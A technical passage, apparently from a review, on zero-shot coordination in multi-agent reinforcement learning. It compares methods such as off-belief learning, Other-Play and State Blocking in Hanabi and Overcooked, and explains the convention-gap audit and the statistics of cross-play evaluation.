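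Any-Play, a related method from 2022, adds a reward for diversity. Wolski and colleagues explain that it aims to coordinate with agents trained by different algorithms, which is closer to ad hoc teamplay than to zero-shot coordination. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) reports that Any-Play's creators found it improved on TrajeDi in a few environments.

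Training with a population prepares an agent for the conventions that population contains but does not rule out any convention, and a game like Hanabi has far too many to cover. When Hu and colleagues trained a population in Hanabi in 2020, cross-play scores stayed low. They later realised that the approach also had to fail in the lever game. If ten partners each favour a different lever, the best response is still to pull one of the nine levers worth 1 point.

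### State Blocking

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making some situations costly for them. If a partner loses points for standing near a certain counter, it has to find another way to do its job. The method trains two policies side by side:

1. The program picks one or more states from earlier games to block. A blocking-aware policy is told which ones, plays with copies of itself, and loses more reward the closer it gets to them.
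2. The main policy plays the original game with the original rewards. Half of its partners are copies of itself and half follow the blocking-aware policy. It isn't told which states they are avoiding.

Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would produce useless partners. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces the expected score, and gradually blocks the most damaging ones less often. The tests use only the main policy.

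The first test was a game in which four agents on a 5 × 5 grid must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, so agents trained in separate self-play runs can easily learn different assignments. Over ten runs, State Blocking averaged 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990 with their training partners and 77 in cross-play, and the best of the other methods reached 236 in cross-play.

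The second test used the original Overcooked. These are cross-play scores in four of its kitchens:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Best other method | State Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, State Blocking's agents scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play with partners from other runs, a drop of almost a third. Removing the blocking-aware partners cut the cross-play score to 38, and removing the self-play partners cut it to 69. Blocking a single state usually worked best, and blocking more made the task too restrictive.

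Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but used the official implementations of the other methods, which may have given theirs an advantage. They also don't list high-entropy self-play among the methods they compared, although it had done well in Overcooked.

A more basic limit is that both games are fully observable. The agents can see where their partners are going and adapt, and they never have to infer hidden information from a signal. The results are therefore about conventions for routes and roles, and don't show whether State Blocking would help with codes like those in Hanabi.

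### Borrowing conventions from people

If an agent's future partners already share conventions, the agent can learn them. Hu and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. One uses a small amount of recorded behaviour to steer self-play towards the group's existing conventions. The other trains a model of human players, then trains the agent to play a best response to that model.

Regularised imitation belongs to the first kind. A network learns to predict human moves from recorded games, and reinforcement learning then improves the policy while penalising it for straying from those predictions:

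maximise J(π) − λ · D(π, π_human)

D measures how far the policy departs from the human model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the pet game, suppose most people switch the light on for dogs. The two codes earn the same reward, but the penalty is smaller for the one people use, so training settles on that code in every run.

Designers can also write conventions into an agent by hand. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) took an agent that plans by simulating possible games and gave it the human convention that a hint can mean "playable now", which several other Hanabi programs had also used. A similar convention for cards that are safe to discard did not improve the agent's play.

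Bredell and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Convention Gap*, add conventions to the set of actions available to a Hanabi agent. The agent still has to learn when to use a convention, but it doesn't have to invent one. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead steers one agent of a pair towards a human convention during training. Examples include "5 Save", which gives priority to hints that protect the 5s, and "The Chop", which the paper describes as discarding the newest card that has received no hint. A partner that expects the oldest such card to be discarded may waste a hint protecting the wrong one.

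Some useful conventions may be hard to learn through off-belief learning. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) trace most of the human players' advantage over the agents to hints that point to a card they don't touch. No level of off-belief learning picked up these hints.

People also find some codes natural without having agreed on them. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) tries to reproduce this with networks that compare the features of a hint with those of the cards. The hints in its hint-and-guess game are cheap talk, so off-belief learning ignores them and does badly. Other-Play would have the same difficulty if it treated the labels as interchangeable, because renaming them would remove the resemblance between hints and cards that makes the code natural.

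Whether an agent should borrow a convention or avoid conventions depends on how many of its future partners share the convention. In the original pet game, the two options break even when 75% of partners share Alice's code and the rest use the opposite one. If 90% share it, using the light earns 8 points on average, compared with 5 for removing the barrier. If only 60% share it, using the light earns 2. Human data from one online club could therefore help an agent play with the club's members but make it play worse with everyone else.

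### The methods compared

| Method | Change in training | What it needs | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Treats past moves as random | A simulator, a belief model and an agreed order of moves | Codes based on a partner's choice of action | Poor coordination on some simultaneous moves |
| Other-Play | Randomly renames interchangeable labels | A list of symmetries | Codes that single out one such label | Rank codes, "any colour" codes, repeat or switch |
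| Expected return symmetries | Other-Play with learned transformations | A pool of strong self-play policies | Many codes beyond simple relabelling | Differences that no one-to-one renaming captures |
| High entropy | Rewards randomness, then plays greedily | A well-chosen α | Codes that break a symmetry | Conventions shared by all runs; misses moves that need a reliable partner |
| TrajeDi, Any-Play | Adds varied partners | A population and a measure of diversity | Dependence on one partner's habits | Conventions missing from the population |
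| State Blocking | Adds partners that avoid certain states | A penalty size and a number of blocked states | Dependence on fixed routes and roles | Codes about hidden information (untested) |
| Human data or built-in conventions | Steers agents towards known conventions | Recorded games or written rules | Codes that the community doesn't use | The community's own codes |

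## Checking how far a trained policy relies on conventions

Cross-play scores alone can't show whether a policy is grounded, so researchers also examine individual plays. A sensible Hanabi player plays a card only with some reason to expect it to succeed. Researchers can replay recorded games to work out how much of that reason came from the rules and how much must have come from elsewhere.

### What players know about the cards they play

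As a check, Hu and colleagues sorted every card an agent played by what the player knew about it at the time: both colour and rank, only colour, only rank, or neither. This knowledge could come from hints or from counting visible cards.

In more than 60% of the plays made by the level 1 off-belief learning agent, both the colour and rank of the card were known, a much higher share than for the other agents. In about 28%, only the rank was known. The researchers inspected these rank-only plays and found that the cards were safe whatever their colour, as any 1 is on the first turn of the game. Agents at higher levels played fewer fully known cards and relied more on what their partner's behaviour implied.

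This check is easy to run, but it doesn't measure risk. "Only rank known" covers both a 1 on the first turn, which cannot fail, and a 3 that fits on just one of five stacks, so someone has to look at the plays to tell them apart. Calculating each play's chance of failure is more informative.

### The literal failure probability

*The Convention Gap* uses the literal failure probability to check how far a trained policy relies on conventions. This is the exact chance, under the grounded belief, that a played card fails because it doesn't fit, computed only from hint content and visible cards.

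The calculation considers every hand x that the player might be holding, given all the hints so far. Each hand gets a weight W(x), the number of ways to deal it from the cards she cannot see. The literal failure probability of a card is then

p̂ = (total weight of the hands in which the card is unplayable) / (total weight of all possible hands)

W(x) = ∏ᵥ mᵥ · (mᵥ − 1) · … · (mᵥ − nᵥ + 1)

where mᵥ is the number of unseen copies of card v and nᵥ is the number of copies in hand x. (A card that does not appear in the hand contributes a factor of 1.) The calculation has to cover the whole hand because hints about one card can rule out possibilities for another. If a player knows that her oldest card is the last unseen red 1, her newest card cannot be a red 1.

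In the paper's example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The player drew her other cards later and knows nothing about them, so they don't affect the calculation. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. She can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in her partner's hand or the discard pile.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies visible | Copies unseen | Playable now? |
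|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The playable cards have a weight of 3 out of a total of 8, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. A player who goes only by the rules should expect the card to fail 62.5% of the time.

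An exact calculation is also easy to check. The researchers analysed 100,545 plays by people and programs. None of the 70,182 plays with a literal failure probability of 0 failed, and all 1,329 plays with a probability of 1 failed.

### The convention gap

The convention gap compares these probabilities with what happened. For N plays,

convention gap = (1/N) · Σᵢ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if play i failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose five plays have literal failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one of them fails. The average prediction is 40% and the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points. A positive gap means that the plays failed less often than the rules alone would predict, and a negative gap means that they failed more often.

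*The Convention Gap* proves that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their visible results, such as which cards a hint touches.
3. The player whose plays are being scored acts only on what she has seen in the game.

The second condition allows a partner to prefer hints that touch two cards, because the player sees how many cards a hint touched. It rules out a partner who prefers to hint playable cards, or one who looks at the player's hand to decide which of his own cards to play.

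The result holds because all the deals that fit what the player has seen are still equally likely, as the literal failure probability assumes. By the first condition, they were equally likely at the start. By the second, the partner would have been equally likely to act as he did under each of them. By the third, the player would have been equally likely to act as she did, including in her choice of which card to play. Each p̂ is therefore the true chance of failure, and the differences between predictions and outcomes average out to zero.

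The same argument applies to any subset of plays defined by what the player had seen before the outcome, such as plays right after a colour hint. It doesn't apply to subsets that depend on later events. If researchers keep only high-scoring games, they drop many failed plays, which raises the gap.

If the first and third conditions hold, a nonzero gap over many games means that the second one failed, so the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. The player may not have used this information, and the two may not have shared a convention.

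### Testing the measure on known partners

The researchers tested the measure with simulated partners designed to give uninformative hints. These partners decided whether to hint, play or discard without looking at anyone's hand. When they hinted, they picked one of the receiver's cards at random and named its colour or rank, using the leak-free method described earlier. The researchers combined two such partners with six kinds of receiver, some cautious and some reckless. Over 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.02.

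They also tried partners that break the second condition. This table shows the gap, in percentage points, for three partners and two receivers:

| Partner | Receiver plays the newest card just hinted | Receiver plays its safest card, if the risk is at most 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Random hints without the leak | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Random choice among legal hints | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| A rule-based agent that hints playable cards | +15.50 | +1.21 |

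Both values in the first row are within sampling error of zero. The second row shows the leak through legal moves. A third receiver, which played random cards, raised the range to between +0.10 and +0.53 percentage points. This leak is small compared with the gaps of trained agents.

In the last row, both receivers had the same partner, but their gaps differ by a factor of almost 13. The cautious receiver mostly played cards that were already close to certain, so the partner's hints could reduce its risk only slightly. The gap therefore depends on both which cards the player chooses to play and how much the partner's choices reveal.

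In the control, cards that no hint had touched failed slightly less often than predicted for one cautious receiver. The difference persisted in six further runs, averaging 0.42 percentage points, but disappeared in a replication of 200,000 games whose design the researchers had fixed in advance. It remains unexplained. The researchers found no error in the calculation, so it may have been chance.

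### The gap at each level

*The Convention Gap* applied the measure to the trained agents that Hu and colleagues had released. Each agent played 1,000 games with a copy of itself. (The release includes a fifth level, which the original paper did not report.)

| Level | Mean literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 | 21.09 |
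| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 | 23.45 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 | 23.97 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 | 24.05 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 | 24.16 |

By the literal measure, level 5's plays were three times as risky as level 1's, yet they failed less than half as often. Most of the change came from cards that only one hint had touched. For these cards, the mean literal failure probability rose from 12.8% at level 1 to 37.3% at level 5, while the actual failure rate fell from 7.8% to 2.9%.

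The theory of off-belief learning does not imply that the gap must grow with each level, so the growth is an empirical finding about these agents. It doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, because Fukushima and Puphal measured five runs at each level from 2 to 5, and the gap increased with level in all five sets. The runs varied more at higher levels, with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points at level 2 and 1.53 at level 5.

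The biggest jump, by far, is from level 1 to level 2, the first level that interprets a partner's choices. From level 3 to level 5, the gap grew by another 4.8 percentage points, but the average score rose by only 0.19 points.

### Why a grounded agent need not score zero

Level 1's gap of +1.57 is small but clearly above zero. A partner who tends to hint playable cards produces a gap like this even if the receiver ignores that tendency. Level-1 agents tend to hint playable cards, which breaks the second condition.

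If the gap came from a private code, it should shrink sharply when an agent plays with a partner from another run. When the researchers paired five separately trained level-1 agents with one another, the gap was still +1.22, close to its value in self-play. This makes a private code unlikely, although a convention that every run had learned would give the same result.

A gap near zero can be misleading too. The researchers paired level 1 with level 5 and measured the gap on level 1's own plays. The overall value was +0.1 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. But the total hid errors in opposite directions:

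| Hints that had touched the played card | Level 1 with itself: gap (share of plays) | Level 1 with level 5: gap (share of plays) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.7 (4.3%) | −19.5 (4.4%) |
| One | +5.0 (39.3%) | +2.5 (30.8%) |
| Two or more | +0.2 (56.4%) | +0.3 (64.8%) |
| All plays | +1.6 | +0.1 |

With a level-5 partner, cards played without a hint failed 77.6% of the time, compared with a literal prediction of 58.2%. As in self-play, level 1 did not treat the missing hint as a warning. Plays of unhinted cards were rare, so they lowered the overall gap by only about 0.85 percentage points, which almost exactly offset what the hinted cards added.

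A gap of zero may also mean that the agent never takes a risk. Four of the seven rule-based agents in the paper's simulations played only cards that were certain to succeed, so their gap is exactly zero with any partner, however much that partner's hints reveal.

### Where the gap comes from

In a follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal divided the gap by situation. A situation contributes its share of plays multiplied by its own gap. At level 5, the results were as follows:

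| Situation when level 5 played the card | Share of plays | Gap in percentage points | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint touched it | 40.4% | +40.3 | 16.3 |
| Right after a rank hint touched it | 24.3% | +11.9 | 2.9 |
| After an earlier hint | 33.7% | +6.4 | 2.2 |
| No hint, newest card | 0.8% | +23.5 | 0.2 |
| No hint, older card | 0.7% | +18.3 | 0.1 |

Fresh colour hints supply 75.1% of the total. Going by the rules alone, 41.1% of the plays made after these hints should have failed, but only 0.8% did. At level 1, the gap in the same situation was +1.0. The researchers conclude that the rise from level to level mostly reflects both partners gradually adopting a single rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. This is how "green" came to mean "play it" in the earlier example.

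The gap is also largest in the middle of the game. At level 5 it was +6.8 percentage points in the first five turns, rose to +36.7 about twenty turns in, and fell again near the end. The actual failure rate stayed between 1.9% and 3.2% throughout, so the gap changed because the agents accepted different amounts of literal risk.

These five situations are rather coarse, so the researchers described each play in more detail, including the order of earlier hints, how long ago they were given and how many hint tokens were left. They used half the games to define categories and the other half to measure them, so that no category would look important merely because of chance patterns in the games used to define it.

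The gaps were largest for cards whose colour the player had known for a while. When level 5 knew only a card's colour and did something else before playing it, the gap was +62.2 percentage points, more than in the main categories of fresh colour hints. This didn't show in the broader situation "after an earlier hint", which also included many safe plays of fully known cards. So the meaning of a colour hint doesn't fade after a turn, and the partner's later decision not to give a warning may even strengthen it.

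Changing level 5's partner shows how much its success depends on this rule. Of the plays level 5 made right after a colour hint, about 1% failed when it played with itself, and 13.3% failed when it played with a level-1 partner, whose colour hints don't reliably mark playable cards. Level 5 used the same policy in both cases, so it inferred more from the level-1 partner's hints than they conveyed.

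### Blocking conventions

A large contribution to the gap doesn't show that an agent needs a convention. To test whether it does, Fukushima and Puphal blocked some of level 5's plays. Whenever an agent was about to play a card from a chosen category, the program removed that option and the agent took the same network's next-best action. Each condition used the same 1,000 decks, so the scores were directly comparable.

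Blocking any common play will lower the score, even if the play has nothing to do with a convention. The experiment therefore included a control that blocked plays at random about as often as the real block did. The additional loss from the real block, compared with this control, is an estimate of the convention's value.

The category that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of all plays and had a gap of +57 percentage points. Blocking it lowered the average score by 0.39 points, while random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 points could be due to chance. Blocking most of the other top categories lowered the score barely more than random blocking did.

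Blocking the top eight categories together lowered the average score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. The gap fell by a third, from 21.3 to 14.3 percentage points.

This is probably because the agents had other ways to use the same information. In a separate test, the researchers stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. Many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. The share of plays in the "after an earlier hint" situation rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for that situation rose from +6.4 to +17.5 percentage points. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, probably in part because of the delay.

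When the researchers banned all plays of cards known only by colour, waiting no longer helped. The score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to +3.5. Fully known cards rose from 35.6% to 60.0% of plays, and agents often discarded instead of playing.

There are two reasons for caution in comparing 1.84 with 0.77. Both figures are total losses, so they include the general disruption that any blocking causes. The joint block also interfered more often than any of the random controls, so the researchers estimated its disruption by extending the control's trend in a straight line. By that estimate, general disruption caused a little over half of the 1.84-point loss. If disruption grows faster than a straight line, it would also explain part of the difference between the joint loss and the sum.

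The second is that the researchers did not retrain the policies. Blocking forced the agents into positions they had rarely or never seen in training, where their networks may be unreliable. When plays of colour-only cards were banned, level 5 averaged about 18.3 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with itself, because level 5 had not learned to wait for more information as level 1 had. The losses are therefore best seen as upper limits on what an agent would lose if it trained without the convention.

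Testing many categories also makes false discoveries likely. Blocking the sixth category seemed to help by 0.25 points compared with random blocking. In a replication with new decks and three agents, the estimate fell to 0.12 points, which was inconclusive under the rule set in advance.

### How to audit a policy

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for auditing a Hanabi agent:

1. **Record complete games.** Save the deck order and every action, replay the games and confirm the final scores. Make sure the agent has no access to hidden cards.
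2. **Calculate the literal failure probability before each play.** Use the whole hand, and check that no play with a probability of 0 failed and none with a probability of 1 succeeded.
3. **Test the code with a partner whose hints are uninformative.** The gap should be zero within sampling error. A partner who picks at random among legal hints is not quite suitable because of the leak.
4. **Report the gap with its two parts.** Give the mean literal failure probability, the actual failure rate, and the share of plays that could not fail. Pool all plays instead of averaging the gaps of individual games, and resample whole games to estimate the uncertainty, since plays within a game are related.
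5. **Break the gap down by situation.** Choose the situations in advance or find them in a separate set of games.
6. **Change the partner.** Include agents from other training runs and other levels.
7. **Block the main conventions, separately and together.** Use the same decks and a random control that blocks plays equally often. To find out whether an agent could do without a convention, retrain it with the block in place.

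A policy with a larger gap can play worse. With the rule-based partner that hinted playable cards, the receiver that always played the newest hinted card had a gap of +15.50 percentage points, but 31.2% of its plays failed. The cautious receiver had a gap of +1.21 percentage points, and 4.9% of its plays failed.

The first of those pairs also shows that a large gap does not prove a shared code. Both agents followed fixed, hand-written rules, and neither had learned anything from the other. A similar gap could come from a player that reads hints as instructions, or from one that has adapted to its partner's habits. The gap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, though swapping partners can help.

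The measure also covers only plays. Some self-play agents use a red hint to mean "discard your first card". The measure doesn't count those discards, so the convention affects the gap only through later plays. An agent could therefore have a gap near zero and still fail with a new partner because of how it discards.

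## Testing with independently trained agents

Pairing an agent with partners it did not train with and measuring the change in score is a more direct test than auditing its plays one by one. The partners may come from other training runs of the same code, from other methods, or from another team's version of the same method. An agent can do well with one of these groups and badly with another.

### The cross-play matrix

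The usual test has three steps:

1. Train the same algorithm S times, changing only the random seed. Each run produces a policy for every seat in the game.
2. Fill in a matrix with S rows and S columns. The cell in row i and column j holds the average score when the policy from run i takes the first seat and the policy from run j takes the second.
3. Compare the average on the diagonal (self-play) with the average off it (cross-play).

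In the notation of Wolski and colleagues, with superscripts for the seats,

SP = (1/S) · Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²)

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

The gap SP − XP is the score the agents lose when they change partners. With five runs, the matrix has 25 cells. Five are on the diagonal, and the other 20 cover ten pairs of runs, each in both seating orders.

The gap has to be read together with the self-play and cross-play scores, because agents can play badly and still have no gap. In the pet game, an Alice who always bails earns 1 point with every Bob, so her gap is zero, but she could have earned 5 by removing the barrier for a Bob who names the pet he sees. When Hu and colleagues tested k-level reasoning in Hanabi, its agents averaged 16.97 with their training partners and 17.17 with agents from other runs. Other methods scored 4 to 7 points more in cross-play. Wolski's team discarded every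 version of their code that scored below 5 in self-play, to avoid mistaking incompetent agents for compatible ones.

### Why ten pairings are not ten observations

Pairing five runs with one another gives ten scores, which are not independent measurements because each run appears in four pairs. If one run produces a weak agent, four of the ten scores drop.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each run i contributes an amount aᵢ to any team it joins, with variance v, and a pair scores aᵢ + aⱼ. A single pair's score then has variance 2v. Someone who treats the ten pairs from five runs as independent divides this by ten and gets 0.2v for the variance of the average. But the average over all pairs is twice the average of the five contributions, so its true variance is 4v/5, or 0.8v. The true standard error is therefore twice the calculated one. For S runs it is √(S − 1) times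 the calculated one, so the understatement grows as researchers add runs. Real scores also depend on how well two particular agents happen to fit, which makes the understatement smaller than in this model.

Playing more games doesn't help. It averages out lucky and unlucky deals, but there are still only five training runs.

Wolski and colleagues ran into this problem with one version of their code, where three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three runs appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs. They instead used a scheme from Forkel and colleagues that pairs each run with only one other run of the same version, so eight runs give four separate pairs. The main advantage is that the four scores are independent, so the error bars can be trusted. Wolski and colleagues present the scheme partly as a way to stop weak runs from dominating the average, but with random pairing,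 a weak run is expected to affect the same share of the four pairs as of the 28.

### Two-player Hanabi in 2021

For the results that made off-belief learning known, Hu and colleagues trained each method five times and evaluated each model on 5,000 games. A team that lost its last life scored zero. The researchers gave Other-Play the same network design as off-belief learning, and also trained it to predict which cards are playable.

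| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-level reasoning | 16.97 ± 1.19 | 17.17 ± 0.98 | −0.20 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 ± 0.03 | 21.77 ± 0.68 | 2.37 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 ± 0.07 | 20.85 ± 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 ± 0.03 | 23.24 ± 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 ± 0.01 | 23.68 ± 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 ± 0.01 | 23.76 ± 0.06 | 0.34 |

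Level 1 agents scored almost as well with agents from other runs as with their own training partners, as the uniqueness theorem predicts. But their cross-play score was about a point below Other-Play's. Other-Play's agents lost more when paired across runs, but in the two-player game they started from a much higher score and still finished ahead. Off-belief learning overtook Other-Play only at level 2, which adds some conventions back.

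At level 4, the two methods were equally strong in self-play, so the two-point difference in cross-play comes from compatibility. The difference is less certain than it looks. If the ± values are standard errors that treat the pairings as independent, it is almost three standard errors, but doubling the standard errors, as in the simple model, would reduce that to about one and a half.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since several methods exceed 24 in cross-play, including ordinary training with a higher entropy bonus.

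### Three players

The advantage was much clearer with three players. Hu and colleagues trained ten runs per method and built every cross-play team from three different runs, which they had found harder than teaming two copies of one agent with one copy of another.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 ± 0.03 | 17.36 ± 0.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 ± 0.05 | 20.41 ± 0.01 |
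| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 ± 0.04 | 22.50 ± 0.01 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 ± 0.03 | 22.85 ± 0.01 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 ± 0.04 | 23.02 ± 0.01 |

Here even level 1, which uses no conventions, beat Other-Play by three points. No plausible correction to the error bars would change that.

One likely reason is that larger teams more often include an agent with a different convention. In the Other-Play experiments of 2020, one of twelve two-player runs learned to communicate mainly through colour hints, while most of the others preferred rank hints. If one run in twelve differs from the rest, it appears in a sixth of possible pairs but a quarter of possible trios. One misread hint can also lose a life for the whole team.

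### Partners trained by other methods

Agents from other runs of the same method are not fully independent, so Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with three partners produced by other methods. One was a human proxy. The other two, Rank Bot and Color Bot, were trained with reinforcement learning and differ in how they signal a partner to play a card.

Suppose the red 1 and red 2 are on the stack and your partner sees you draw a red 3. Rank Bot would say "3" and expect you to play the card, while Color Bot would say "red". If the other stacks are empty and you can see no other cards, the grounded probability that your card is playable is 2/10 after "3" and 2/8 after "red", so a grounded player would wait in both cases.

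Rank Bot comes from ordinary Other-Play training, which tends to settle on rank hints. Color Bot took more work because runs that prefer colour are rare. The researchers gave the agent a small extra reward for each colour hint during the first half of training and removed it in the second half. This also encouraged other arbitrary conventions. Results became more consistent when the researchers also hid the partner's last action from the network's input.

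| Agent tested | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play agents from 2020 | 7.29 ± 1.40 | 0.18 ± 0.06 |
| Other-Play | 22.81 ± 0.87 | 4.05 ± 0.37 |
| k-level reasoning | 14.80 ± 1.77 | 12.36 ± 1.44 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 10.83 ± 0.26 | 13.21 ± 0.34 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.99 ± 0.30 | 18.74 ± 0.46 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 15.61 ± 0.34 | 20.68 ± 0.44 |
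| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 14.46 ± 0.59 | 21.78 ± 0.42 |

The highest score in the Rank Bot column, 22.81, comes from pairing Other-Play with itself, because Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play runs, picked at random. The score is therefore comparable to the cross-play score of 21.77, and comparing it with the other methods' scores in the column is unfair. Color Bot is a better test of how Other-Play performs with an unfamiliar partner, and Other-Play averaged 4.05 with it.

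The grounded agent, level 1, scored 10.83 with Rank Bot. This is about half of what it scores with another level 1 agent, and four points less than the k-level agents scored with Rank Bot, though they were much weaker in cross-play. Grounding keeps an agent from reading too much into its partner's hints, but it can't stop the partner from misreading the agent's hints in this way. Level 1 sometimes names a card's rank only because that is the more informative hint, and Rank Bot may take it as an instruction to play the card. Level 1 also ignores what Rank Bot's hints imply. Hu and colleagues don't separate these two causes. One way to do so would be to count the lives each player loses.

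Scores with Color Bot rose with level, while scores with Rank Bot peaked at level 2 and then fell. Both trends fit Fukushima and Puphal's finding that higher levels of the hierarchy increasingly treat a colour hint as a signal to play. This is nearly Color Bot's convention, and it clashes with Rank Bot's. With Rank Bot, the change from level 2 to level 3 is within the noise, but the drop from level 2 to level 4 is 1.53 points, a little over twice its standard error.

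The best number of levels therefore depends on the partners. Level 4 scores 3.04 points more than level 2 with Color Bot and 1.53 fewer with Rank Bot, so it is better if more than about a third of partners resemble Color Bot and the rest resemble Rank Bot. A designer who knows nothing about the partners and worries about the worst case would stop at level 2.

The results in these two columns may not generalise to all partners that prefer ranks or colours. The ± values reflect differences between the runs being tested, but the partner in the Rank Bot column is always the same agent. A different Other-Play run might have given quite different scores.

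### What agreement between copies shows

Hu and colleagues conclude that progress in cross-play carried over to unfamiliar partners and to their human proxy. This was broadly true, since levels 2 to 4 beat level 1 in every test. But cross-play scores did not reliably predict how well an agent would do with a particular partner. Level 1 scored almost four points higher than the k-level agents in cross-play but four points lower with Rank Bot. Other-Play scored higher than level 1 in cross-play but far lower with Color Bot. Between levels 2 and 4, the cross-play score rose while the score with Rank Bot fell.

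Treutlein and colleagues had shown in the same year how far apart the two can be. They used the game with two levers and two rounds, in which a pair that matches at first can settle on either repeating or switching. A match scores 1 point and a mismatch −1, and both players pull at random in the first round and again after a mismatch. Two players with the same habit average

½ · (1 + 1) + ½ · (−1 + 0) = 0.5

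and a player who repeats, paired with one who switches, averages

½ · (1 − 1) + ½ · (−1 + 0) = −0.5

Other-Play learned the two habits equally often, so the average over separate runs is around zero. The researchers then added a tie-breaker, in which each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that a scoring network with fixed random weights rates highest. The network turns each game history into a number, and a policy's rating is the average of these numbers over its games. Because all designers generate the network from the same seed, they tend to prefer the same habit.

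A designer who trains more candidates is more likely to have one with the preferred habit. If the habits are equally common and the same one always gets the higher rating, two designers with one candidate each end up compatible half the time. This rises to 62.5% with two candidates each and 88% with four. In the experiments, which used 320 trained policies and up to 32 candidates per designer, cross-play scores came close to the maximum.

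The convention behind this score is arbitrary. Another seed for the scoring network could have favoured the opposite habit, and a newcomer who doesn't know about the network has an even chance of guessing wrong. A near-perfect cross-play score can therefore come from something shared in the designers' code, and a matrix in which all runs share that code can't show this.

The problem is harder to detect in a second example, the asymmetric lever game. One of the two players has an extra task in a third round, so the players can tell their roles apart. If they fail to match in the first round, the best policies under Other-Play have one particular player switch levers while the other stays. The game gives no reason for either player to be the one who switches, and Treutlein and colleagues think a sensible stranger would choose at random. Yet training alone favored one version, which dominated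 across runs. Anyone who looked only at cross-play would have seen fairly compatible agents and might have concluded that the policy was a natural one.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter setting. Designers can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but they cannot share random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the boundary is vague. For off-belief learning, "start from random play" is clearly a high-level idea and the temperature is a parameter, but the number of levels could be either. The 2021 Hanabi matrices fall well short of this standard because only the seeds differed between runs.

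### Separate implementations

A strict test would have several teams program the same algorithm from its description. Wolski and colleagues approximated this in August 2026 by varying details that programmers tend to choose differently. They began with three kinds of network and two entropy settings, then varied settings such as the learning rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of hidden layers, the discount on future rewards and the limits on how far one update can change the network.

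This produced 22 implementations of Other-Play. With eight seeds each, the researchers trained 176 policies for the card game Yokai, at up to nine hours per policy on one graphics card. Eleven implementations failed the self-play threshold. For the other eleven, the average cross-play scores were:

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
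| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is 0.04 points, and the two intervals are consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.3 in either direction. Even 0.3 is small, which suggests that sharing code didn't inflate Other-Play's score in the usual test with different seeds.

The implementations were probably more alike than separate teams' would be, because one team chose all the variations and every version used the same base algorithm and the same understanding of what Other-Play requires. Two teams working from a written description might disagree on something larger, such as which symmetries to include. The filter also removed all the networks without memory, so the surviving versions had more in common than the original 22.

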